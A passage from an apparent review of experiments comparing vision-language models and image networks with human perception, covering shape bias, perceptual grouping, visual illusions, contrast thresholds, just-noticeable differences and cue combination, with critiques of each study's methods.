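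The students therefore learned something general about how people relate objects. Under the thin notion of a concept used here, imitation that extends to new images and tasks counts as sharing that part of the concept. But the other parts don't follow automatically. AligNet training hardly changed judgements about small distorted patches of an image, and it made little difference to similarities within fruits, furniture or vegetables. One network trained on AligNet alone, from random weights, matched human judgements on THINGS almost as well as the other students did, but it reached only about 27% accuracy on ImageNet after one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size.

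Fitted models are also weak evidence of what networks learn by themselves, and the same limit applies to Firestone's argument about retrained networks. The teacher needed only a linear transformation to come close to the human ceiling, so SigLIP's vectors must already have contained most of the relevant information. But similarities computed from the untransformed vectors weighted that information wrongly.

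E and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the 2024 study of language models, think that matching people's choices is only mimicry and that a model should also learn the reasons for them. For each human judgement, they found the dimension that most influenced the choice, had a language model write an explanation based on it, and trained VLMs to produce the explanation before the answer. This training raised agreement from 53.4% to 56.8% for a version of Qwen3-VL with about 4 billion parameters, and from 55.4% to 56.2% for one with about 30 billion, both far below the ceiling of 68.7%. Merely naming the decisive dimension in the prompt lowered the smaller model's score to 49.0%.

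This training may well teach a VLM which properties matter to people, but the VLM could still be mimicking them. Nobody asked the participants for their reasons. A language model wrote the explanations by elaborating on a statistical estimate, so a VLM that learns to reproduce them is imitating explanations as well as choices.

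## Object recognition and grouping in models that answer in words

Experimenters can ask a VLM for its choice directly, whereas with an image network or encoder they have to derive one from probabilities or vectors. But a VLM's answer depends on how it handles the question as well as on how it processes the image, so experiments can go wrong in new ways.

### Replacing the buttons with a prompt

Athreya and Malladi tested VLMs on silhouettes with a prompt that asked what object was shown and listed the 16 usual categories. A program took the first category named in the reply as the answer. This rule would wrongly score "not a cat but a dog" as "cat". Asking for a single word or letter avoids most such errors.

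Some replies contain no usable answer. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, counted these as wrong, which lowered GPT-4V's score because it refused to answer for 131 of 1,280 images. Athreya and Malladi leave them out, arguing that a refusal reflects how a model follows instructions, not what it perceives. The safest course is to report the lowest and highest possible scores. For example, GPT-5.4-Pro gave no usable answer for six of 80 silhouettes and matched the most common human answer on 86.5% of the other 74, so its score on all 80 would lie between 80.0% and 87.5%. Sometimes the software around the model is at fault. *CogArena* (2026), which has models take part in online behavioural experiments, excluded two models because its browser tool rejected the format of their actions.

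Some models favour one answer whatever the image shows. If people choose the first picture in 39% of odd-one-out trials, a model that always answers "1" scores 39%, so other models' scores should be compared with that figure rather than the 33% expected from random guessing. Experimenters can remove this advantage by showing every triplet in all six orders. Models can also favour a particular response, such as a direction, rather than a picture's position. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked four commercial VLMs which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. Grok's and Gemini's errors were concentrated on "right" and Claude's on "down".

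Asking the same question again doesn't reveal this kind of fault. In its fast mode, Gemini was 96% consistent with itself on the eye charts but only 43% accurate. Repeated runs of one model also can't replace a panel of different people. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had models mark items on computer screens, and when GPT-6.1 made an error, a second call to GPT-6.1 gave the same wrong point 83% of the time, compared with 39% for a call to a different model. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a language experiment, found that cloud models varied from run to run even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word.

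Researchers should vary the wording of their prompts, since this is easy to do and the effects are hard to predict. Instructing models not to miss anything made no measurable difference in *From Seeing to Reporting*, while *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) concerns a case where the question matters.

Viewing time is the hardest condition to match. A VLM can keep using the image for as long as it generates text, and many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Reducing that reasoning does not reproduce a 200-millisecond glimpse, and it can change how models rank. On the eye charts, GPT was the most accurate model in fast mode (97.0%) and Grok in thinking mode (96.6%). Experimenters can instead give people unlimited viewing time, but the experiment then no longer tests fast recognition.

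A model may have met a public test image during training, perhaps with its label. New or private images avoid this problem, but existing human data can't be reused with them. An easier check is to ask the question without the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, excludes questions that can be answered from the text alone. This check finds questions with guessable answers but doesn't detect memorised images.

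### Shape bias, and how far a prompt can shift it

Gavrikov and colleagues ran the standard cue-conflict images on an early generation of VLMs, including LLaVA, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. In one task, the model picked one of the 16 categories by letter from a list. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and a separate text model matched the caption to the category closest in meaning. Among models that could do both tasks, the average shape bias was 61.6% with the list and 63.9% with captions. Both averages fall between the 22% of a standard ResNet-50 and the 96% of people.

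Their comparison of 11 VLMs with the encoders inside them doesn't support their conclusion that VLMs are more biased towards shape than image encoders are. Five VLMs had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and they ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. It seems safer to say that a VLM gets most of its shape bias from its encoder, and that the language model can raise or lower it slightly.

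The language model does change individual answers. Error consistency (κ) between a VLM and its own encoder ranged from .51 to .79, and the VLMs were less accurate on these images than their encoders. In the three VLMs whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly all the probability went to one option. When LLaVA-NeXT 7B answered with the shape or the texture, its top two choices included both cues only 17.7% of the time. The encoder passes on information about both cues, but the language model apparently discards one of them.

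Gavrikov and colleagues tested how far wording alone could shift the bias, first with prompts they wrote themselves, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." Prompts about shape often gave much the same result as neutral ones, while prompts about texture had more effect. They then had a language model search for prompts, giving it the accuracy and shape bias that each prompt produced before it proposed the next. For the VLM InternVL-Chat 1.1, this produced shape biases from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy.

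That 23-point spread is about as wide as the spread across all the VLMs in the list task (52.9% to 73.8%), so a VLM's shape bias is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. But the search tailored the prompt to the test images themselves, so ordinary rewording should matter less. A similar search changed the preference for coarse over fine detail by only about six points in each of two models.

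In the original cue-conflict experiment, people told to name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%. InternVL reached only about that level with the prompt that pushed it hardest towards shape.

### Forty-five models on four grouping tasks

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi published a much broader comparison. Its subject is perceptual grouping, which Gestalt psychologists began to study in the early twentieth century. People see a scatter of red and blue dots as two groups, for example, and a black outline as a whole animal. The researchers collected no new human data. They took four tasks from published experiments:

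- Silhouettes: name the object in a filled black shape. The 80 images are half of the set from the original texture-bias experiments, with the answers of the same ten people.
- Odd colour: pick the colour least like the other two. There are 120 trials, one for every possible set of three from a standard ten-colour chart palette, and the reference is similarity judgements from 20 online workers.
- Odd object: pick the odd one out of three THINGS photographs. There are 500 trials, scored against the choice that most people made.
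- Counting colours: say how many differently coloured groups of dots a scatterplot contains. There are 40 plots. No human answers exist for them, only a published estimate that people can keep track of about six to 12 colours.

The 45 models comprise 15 image encoders, seven small open VLMs with up to 8 billion parameters, and 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the odd-one-out tasks, the encoders processed each picture separately, while the VLMs got one image with the three pictures side by side, numbered. These are some of the results, with percentages of correct answers for silhouettes and of agreement with people for the other two tasks:

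| Observer | Silhouettes, accuracy | Silhouettes, κ with people | Odd colour | Odd object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | .489 | – | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | .589 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | .536 | 45.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | .510 | 73.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1 | .493 | 76.7 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | .478 | 72.5 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | .329 | 35.0 | 41.2 |
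| CLIP | 75.0 | .453 | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | .365 | 51.7 | 45.6 |
| DINOv2 | 80.0 | .441 | 70.0 | 43.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0 | .452 | 35.0 | 32.2 |
| Always the same answer | 6.2 | 0 | 35 | 39 |

The 86.3% for people is how often the majority choice is the same when the test is repeated. It is higher than the ceiling of about two thirds given earlier for THINGS because that ceiling applies to individual answers.

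On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those (the first four in the table) reached the human–human κ ceiling of 0.489. The other 30 had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling. More accurate models tended to have a higher κ, but the rank correlation was only 0.38.

Human-like performance on one task is weak evidence of human-like performance on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ on silhouettes, but in the odd-one-out task it picked the same object as people in 40.4% of trials, hardly more than if it had always answered "1". GPT-5.4 did no better. Rank correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so some tasks share something, but no single task is enough to certify a model as human-like on the rest.

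None of the seven small open VLMs beat the 39% floor on odd objects, and several gave nearly the same position every time. These scores don't show that the models can't tell which objects are alike. LLaVA-1.5 is built on a CLIP encoder, and a smaller CLIP encoder reached 49.8% on the same triplets, so the information may well be present in LLaVA's encoder but fail to reach the answer. The VLMs also had a harder task, because they had to compare three numbered pictures in one image, while the encoders processed each picture separately. Some closed models can clearly do this, since ten beat the best encoder on odd objects and eight did so on odd colours. Even so, the best score on odd objects, 56.2% for GPT-5.5, is far below 86.3%.

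Counting colours is the weakest of the four tests. Scores ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 92.5% for BEiT, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden patches, but a readout fitted to similar plots helped the encoders. No family of models showed the expected drop in accuracy between 6 and 12 colours. There are no human answers to the same plots, so it isn't certain that people would show the drop either.

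### How much the silhouettes can settle

With 80 images, each one accounts for 1.25 percentage points of accuracy, and κ is even less certain. Athreya and Malladi report that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling, so it extends at least 0.10 below the model's score. Eighteen other models fell short of the ceiling by 0.10 or less. If their intervals are about as wide, the data can't show that those models are less consistent with people than people are with each other. The finding that only four models reached the ceiling therefore depends a good deal on chance variation in the estimates. GPT-5.4-Pro exceeded it by just 0.004, and its score leaves out the six silhouettes it didn't answer.

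The top score is also suspect because it is the highest of 45. Successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, scored .431, .589, .329 and .389. Some of this variation is probably luck, though changes in training may also have contributed. The intervals account only for the choice of images. They omit variation between runs because each closed model ran once.

Unequal accuracy caps κ, so Athreya and Malladi aren't quite right that accuracy leaves κ free to vary. Against a person of average accuracy, SigLIP could reach a κ of at most about .66 and Claude Opus 4.6 about .85. The cap explains only some of the difference between the two models, because SigLIP reached a little over half of its maximum and Opus more than two thirds.

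Athreya and Malladi also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer, right or wrong. This count is better evidence than κ that the leading models resemble people here. An observer that is simply good at the task should give the most common human answer less often than the correct one, because it will be right on some images that most people get wrong. All four leading models gave the human answer slightly more often than the correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the human answer on 65 of the 80 images and the correct answer on 62, so when it failed, it often made the same mistake as people. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate, with 66 correct answers, but gave the human answer on only 57 images. Opus 4.6's margin of three images is small, but it is consistent with the κ results.

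The models could have memorised the answers, since Geirhos and colleagues presented the silhouettes at a conference in 2019 and both the images and the human responses are public. Memorised labels would raise accuracy, which makes the finding that 34 models beat people less impressive, but they would not by themselves produce human errors. Memorisation would raise κ only if a model had absorbed the trial-by-trial human data and linked it to the right images, which is possible but far-fetched. Testing models and people on new silhouettes would show whether memorisation affected the results.

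Timing is a bigger problem for the accuracy comparison, because people saw each silhouette only briefly while the models had no time limit. People with unlimited time would probably score well above 71.9%, and might also agree with one another more. The ceiling that four models reached therefore applies to people who see the silhouettes briefly.

### Two exams that people find easy

Two accuracy tests from 2026 show that current VLMs, despite the silhouette results, cannot handle everything that people see at a glance. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced 17 tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as following a rope through a tangle, counting the separate fields in an aerial view, or finding every patch of cloth with the same outline as a template. A program generates the exact layout, and an image generator then makes it look like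 a photograph. Each task has five images, for a total of 85.

Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per image. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. More reasoning did not help much. Without the image, GPT-5.5 solved two of the 85, the same number it solved with the image but no reasoning.

Models score much higher on Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November. It has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when a model had to get every variant in a family right consistently across repeated runs. The highest score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's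 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the models often misjudged position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. He also reports that 316 of the questions include an image. That is 58% of the total, so vision is over-represented among the errors, but by less than the 73% figure alone would suggest.

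The selection of questions exaggerates how often models fail on simple things. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to find the failure absurd. No one searched for questions that people get wrong and models get right. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it makes the exam unsuitable for comparing people and models overall. The exam is, however, better protected against memorisation than the silhouettes, because 432 of its questions are private.

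Neither exam provides much evidence about a model's concepts. A model that loses track of a rope after two crossings may still call the same things ropes that people do, use the same cues to recognize them, and judge ropes to be more like string than like snakes. It lacks a way of keeping its place, which looks like a limit on performance, in Firestone's terms. The results with tools support this reading. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6% when it could write and run its own image-processing code, and it could hardly have written code to count separate regions without some grasp of what a separate region is.

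A fairer comparison would follow Firestone's rule and limit humans the way machines are limited. If people saw the tangled rope for only 200 milliseconds, they would surely fail too, and we wouldn't conclude that they had a strange concept of rope. Showing people the same images for different lengths of time would reveal how much of the gap between people and models comes from people being able to look again.

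The scoring also makes it hard to tell what the models perceived. An answer of 11 regions when there are 10 gets no credit, and models typically undercounted more as the true number grew. On tasks that asked for differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest reasoning settings missed every real difference and raised no false alarms, because it nearly always answered that there were none. Zhang and colleagues call this a response bias, but it is unclear whether the model detects nothing or detects something and applies a very strict criterion for reporting it. Psychophysicists usually avoid this ambiguity by telling the observer that exactly one of two pairs differs and asking which one, so that "none" is not an available answer.

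Some of the failures could still be evidence about concepts. If a model truly can't detect that two silhouettes differ, its categories can't depend on that difference, while people's might. *HumanSightBench* checks that people can solve each of its questions, and it rightly treats a model's failure as evidence of a gap in capability but not of the gap's cause.

Success is just as ambiguous, because a model could score perfectly on both tests and still label the cat with elephant skin an elephant.

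*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers a decade of models that describe scenes. Newer models make fewer errors of every type. The only type that remained significant was relying on different parts of the image than people do, which suggests that this difference may persist.

### The newest models

No published experiment appears to have compared Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 with people image by image on recognition or grouping. Humanity's First Exam includes GPT-6.2 Astra but measures accuracy, not whether the model and people respond alike to each image. The 45-model comparison covers older models, and the jumps between successive versions of Claude Opus make it unwise to extrapolate from older models to newer ones.

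The closest recent evidence comes from *CueClash* (November 2026), which applies the logic of cue conflict to three-dimensional relations. In half of its 600 questions, a cue in the flat picture points to the right answer, and in the other half it points to the wrong one. GPT-5.5 got 96.0% right when the cue was helpful and about 61% when it was misleading, while Gemini 3.6 Flash got 94.0% and 69.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 95.5% right when it received the objects' ground coordinates as text instead of an image, so it could work out the relations once it had the positions. These results show which cue the models follow. Comparing the models with people would require people's answers to the same pictures, since people can also misjudge depth when a cue is misleading.

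*CogGym* (2026) includes human answers from 82 experiments with images, though these cover cognition in general, not just perception. It measures how much of the variation in people's average responses a model accounts for. GPT-4o accounted for 30%, Claude Opus 4.7 for 45% and GPT-5.2 for 47%, compared with 95% for a human reference group.

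## Illusions and detection thresholds in multimodal models

Visual illusions cause people to make predictable errors. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines have fins at their ends, and the line whose fins spread outward looks longer. Nearly everyone makes this mistake, and the line still looks longer after they have measured it. Such predictable errors make illusions a good way to probe a visual system because, as in object recognition, shared errors are better evidence of similarity than shared correct answers.

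Famous illusions are a poor test of VLMs because the web is full of these figures and their explanations. A model may have been trained on text saying that the two lines in a figure are equal and that one looks longer, so it could give either answer without comparing the lines.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested for recall with VI-Probe, a set of 27 classic illusions in original and altered versions. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered version the discs really do differ, so a model that remembers "they are equal" gets it wrong. Both versions also exist without the inducers, the parts of the picture that cause the illusion. Each model had to say whether the two targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different. It scored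 only if both answers were right, so random answers would score 25%. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, no inducers | Altered, no inducers | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9 | 15.6 | 89.3 | 24.2 | 0.96 |
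| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

R compares how much the alteration changes accuracy with and without the inducers:

R = |original − altered, with inducers| / |original − altered, without inducers|

Sun and colleagues use R to distinguish how the models fail. They conclude that memory overrides vision in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (R well above 1), that the two compete in Claude Opus 4.1 (R about 1), and that the Qwen models have weak vision to begin with (R below 1).

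The diagnosis of GPT-5 is convincing because it noticed about half of the real differences when the inducers were absent and almost none when they were present. The other diagnoses are less convincing. An R of 1 only means that the inducers reduced a model's accuracy equally on the original and altered images, which would also happen if they just made the picture harder to read. Qwen3-VL-32B and Opus also get different explanations, even though their R values are nearly the same (0.96 and 1.01). GPT-5's accuracy without inducers fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration got stronger, which is puzzling because larger differences should be easier to see.

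When told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, GPT-5 became 64 points more accurate on altered size illusions but 84 points less accurate on the originals. Sun and colleagues think this shows that GPT-5 can see the difference when it doesn't rely on memory. But the figures would be much the same if the model had merely switched from answering "same" to "different".

A competition entry on the same problem did far better by editing the pictures. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 90.5% on 630 images with Claude Opus 4.6. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, their program cut out the discs and laid a mirror image of one over the other, so any difference in size showed up as a ring. This editing helps the model answer correctly but removes the illusion, so the result doesn't show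 how the model handles the original picture.

### How it looks and how it is

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 25 classic illusions from scratch, each in three versions:

- Normal: the illusion itself.
- Reversed: the inducers favour the other answer. In the Müller-Lyer figure the fins change places, so the other line looks longer. Some illusions have no other side to favour, and these appear in a different form with the same expected answer.
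- Control: the inducers are gone, so the picture looks the way it is. For 11 of the illusions, half of the controls contain a real difference of 10%, to check that the model can detect one.

Four drawings of each version, with varied colours, sizes and positions, made 300 images. Watanabe asked about each image at eight levels of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer figure they are:

| Level | Instruction |
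|---|---|
| −1 | States falsely that one line is slightly longer (the one that should look shorter), then asks which looks longer |
| 0 | Asks which line looks longer |
| 1 | Warns the model not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | Asks which line is actually longer |
| 3 | Says that the picture is an illusion |
| 4 | Says that it is an illusion of length |
| 5 | Names the illusion |
| 6 | States that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer even so |

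The questions at every level except level 2 are about appearance. The observers were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking (reasoning before answering). With three wordings of each question and 16 repeats, they gave 460,800 answers.

Counting illusory answers isn't enough, because a model might simply like the word "top". For the 13 illusions with two sides, Watanabe therefore used a direction measure:

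D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

The count includes both the normal and reversed images. A model that always answers "top" follows the illusion in one version but not the other, so its D is 0.5. If a model names a side 200 times and 170 of those answers follow the illusion, its D is 0.85. Like shape bias, D leaves out some answers, in this case "same".

The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, the measure is Δ, the share of illusory answers on the illusion images minus the share on the control images. If a model reports motion equally often in both, Δ is 0.

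| Model | Illusory answers, asked for the fact | Illusory answers, told the truth | D, told the truth | Illusions with a stimulus-driven effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

An effect counts as stimulus-driven if D is reliably above 0.5 or Δ is reliably above 0. Sonnet's D is 0.85 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.96).

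The models almost never gave the illusory answer when asked which line was actually longer, but they usually did when asked which looked longer. For the second question, it made little difference whether Watanabe told them that the image was an illusion, which illusion it was, or what the true answer was. Only the warning reduced the number of illusory answers. So one word, "looks" or "actually", can decide a model's answer, which matters if someone describes a goal in terms of how things appear.

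The correct answers to the factual question are weak evidence that the models compared the lines. The correct answer on the two-sided illusion images was always "same", so a model could have remembered it, as GPT-5 apparently did in VI-Probe. The models detected the real 10% differences nearly every time in all settings except Haiku without thinking, but those differences appeared only in controls without inducers. Nobody tested these two models on a Müller-Lyer figure whose lines really differ.

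Results vary a lot between illusions. With thinking, and after being told the truth, Sonnet had a D of 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. Its D was 0.50 for the Jastrow illusion, in which two equal curved shapes look unequal. A model that always names the same side would also score 0.50.

Tomer Ullman found in 2024 that VLMs report illusions in pictures that lack the cause of the illusion. Watanabe got the same result with control versions of the Fraser spiral, the Kanizsa triangle, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, the Ouchi pattern and the rotating snakes. In 94–100% of answers, the models said that the control versions of the rings and the Ouchi pattern moved or shimmered. They must have recognised the figure and given the answer usually associated with it.

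The models did not simply agree with whatever the prompt stated, either. At level −1, 81–87% of side answers on the illusion images followed the illusion and contradicted the false statement. On the controls, which had no illusion, 84% of Sonnet's side answers agreed with the false statement. Haiku without thinking tended to contradict the statement on the controls as well, so its result on the illusion images means little.

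Reversing the inducers rules out a preference for one side, but it doesn't show that the models see the illusions as people do. A model that has read that lines with outward fins look longer can find the fins in any new drawing and apply the rule. The rotating snakes suggest that this happens. Sonnet with thinking nearly always named the direction of rotation that the order of light and dark predicts (D = 0.98–0.99), but it also reported rotation in controls that people see as still. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't separate this from something more like human perception.

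Watanabe collected no human data, so the experiment can't show whether the models' illusions are as strong as people's. The expected direction of each illusion came from earlier research, and some of the new drawings may affect people only weakly.

### An illusion that few people have written about

Using an obscure illusion should mostly prevent models from answering from memory. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used one that had been online since 2018 but attracted almost no attention. A short line slopes upward in the bottom left corner, and 11 dots run down the right edge. The line, if extended, would hit the top dot. The 131 human participants picked a dot between the fourth and fifth on average, and only six picked the top one. Five VLMs, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet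 4.6, erred in the same direction. When the researchers asked four VLMs to name the illusion, none succeeded in 80 attempts.

The comparison has a serious flaw, though. The illusion index runs from 0 for the top dot to 10 for the bottom dot, so any mistake counts as the human mistake. A model that picked dots at random, or always picked the middle one, would average 5. People scored 4.15 and the models scored 4.91, 4.95, 5.17, 6.04 and 7.78. These scores are consistent with either a shared illusion or guessing. The researchers say that future experiments should put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

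Watanabe and colleagues' analysis of the internals of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is more informative. A simple readout trained on the output of its image encoder located the correct dot with an average error of less than one dot, while the model's answers were off by more than four. The encoder had therefore captured the slope of the line well, and the error arose later. They also read out the most likely digit at each of the language model's 64 layers. The correct answer, "1", ranked first in the middle layers, but "5" later replaced it. They infer that late layers replace a correct answer with a humanlike one. But the correct answer was always "1", which may have ranked first only because it is a common default.

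The wording of the prompt hardly mattered here. The average answer was 5.45 for the basic question and stayed close to that when the prompt named the illusion, told the model to ignore prior knowledge, or began with one of 390 preambles, some of which told the model it was a sniper or an octopus. The average moved nearly to the top dot only when the prompt revealed the answer.

### Measuring a threshold

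Illusions reveal the direction of an observer's errors, whereas thresholds measure how small a difference the observer can detect. To find a threshold for contrast, an experimenter shows a pattern at many contrasts and plots how often the observer reports seeing it. The resulting curve is the psychometric function, and a common formula for it is the Weibull function:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

P(c) is the probability of a "yes" at contrast c. The parameter α sets where the curve rises (at c = α, P is 63%), and β sets how steeply. If the threshold is the contrast at which P reaches 50%, solving for c gives

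threshold = α × (ln 2)^(1/β)

With α = 0.10 and β = 3, the threshold is about 0.089. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, or about 11.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open VLMs on patches of noise filtered to a particular spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles per degree of the visual field. The researchers varied the contrast in 160 steps, asked the models whether the image contained a pattern, and fitted a separate curve for each frequency and each of 25 prompts. People are most sensitive to patterns at about four to six cycles per degree and less sensitive to coarser and finer ones.

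No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape (a correlation of 0.86) but had one of the largest errors in height. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest error in height, but its correlation was only 0.54. The match in shape also depends on the researchers' assumption that 64 pixels span one degree of visual angle. A model has no viewing distance, so they had to choose a value, and a different choice would shift the model's curve sideways relative to the human curve.

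The results also depended on the prompt, much more for the InternVL2.5 models than for LLaVA-1.5. Some of this is reasonable, since a person looking at filtered noise might also answer differently when asked about "a motif", "a design" or "a noise". A bigger problem is that yes/no answers mix sensitivity with willingness to say yes, as they did when GPT-5.5 had to spot differences between panels. The formula makes P exactly 0 at zero contrast, so it can't represent a model that reports patterns in blank images, and would make such a model seem very sensitive.

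The curves do seem to capture a sensitivity that affects other tasks. The researchers tested two InternVL3 models on ordinary photographs, removing or adding noise to one frequency band at a time while keeping the overall amount of change constant. Classification suffered most when they altered the bands where the model's measured sensitivity was highest.

### Just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer can detect between two images. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, estimated it for 20 models like this:

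1. Pair the original image with versions distorted at level 1, level 2 and so on, usually up to level 50.
2. For each pair, ask whether there is a noticeable difference, and have the model explain its answer.
3. Use a separate language model to discard answers that the explanation contradicts.
4. Take the first level at which the model reports a difference and keeps reporting it at the next two levels.

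Twelve people provided the comparison. These are some of the average levels at which observers first noticed a change, so lower numbers mean finer discrimination (JPEG compression runs to level 100):

| Observer | Blur | Brightness | Contrast | Noise | JPEG | Text watermark | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.2 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 52.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 19.7 | 15.6 | 8.7 | 44.4 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
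| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 41.3 | 25.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.9 | 32.6 | 29.4 | 12.8 | 97.2 | 29.6 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.7 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 49.1 | 99.6 | 48.9 | 47.3 |

The best of these models, which are now dated, matched people on blur and detected JPEG compression at lower levels than people did. But changes in contrast had to be much larger, and watermarks much more visible, for the models to notice them. The human task was easier in one respect, because people reported when they saw the image flicker, which makes a small change stand out, while the models had to compare two separate images.

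Over 80% of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's answers were invalid, so its near-maximum thresholds don't prove that it could barely detect the changes. In a pilot experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a contrast difference for about 75% of the smallest changes, which people couldn't see. Yet its contrast threshold in the main experiment was 36 out of 50. Such different results suggest that the threshold reflects the model's answering habits at least as much as its ability to detect differences.

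Prompt wording again had a large effect. When the prompt named the kind of distortion, the four tested models' thresholds fell by an average of 38.4% for blur and 68.1% for banding, which is visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient.

### Contrast and colourfulness above threshold

Most differences that matter in everyday pictures are well above threshold. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, took ten scenes, each processed in seven ways, and asked which of two versions had more contrast, which was more colourful and which was better overall. Twenty people had already compared the same images on a calibrated display. The researchers turned each observer's choices into a ranking of the seven versions and correlated the models' rankings with the human one:

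| Model | Contrast | Colourfulness | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 |

With only seven versions to rank, correlations below about 0.77 are not statistically significant, so most differences between these models could be due to chance. A model can also answer consistently without agreeing closely with people. Claude gave inconsistent answers across three runs on only 1.9% of contrast comparisons, fewer than any other model, yet its contrast ranking agreed only moderately with the human one. GPT-5.2 was less consistent on overall preference (7.6% inconsistent) but agreed with people best.

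### Combining two cues

Cue-conflict images show which cue wins. A related method measures how much weight each cue gets when neither is perfectly reliable. People who judge an object's size by sight and touch come close to the best possible weighted average, in which each cue's weight depends on its variance σ² (how much estimates based on that cue alone scatter):

weight of cue 1 = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

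Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models against this rule. The models received text, an image or both, and estimated the position of a marker, the ratio of two line lengths, or the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined cues poorly. On the winding path, its relative error was 0.01 with text and 0.20 with the image. If we use these errors as σ, the image should get a weight of 25 / 10,025, or about 0.25%. The model should have almost ignored the image, but the image still shifted its answers away from the text. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the formula, which is possible because the formula gives the best weighted average and a model can combine cues in more complicated ways. Many models also gave a blurred image less weight when estimating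 the ratio of the lines, as we would expect people to.

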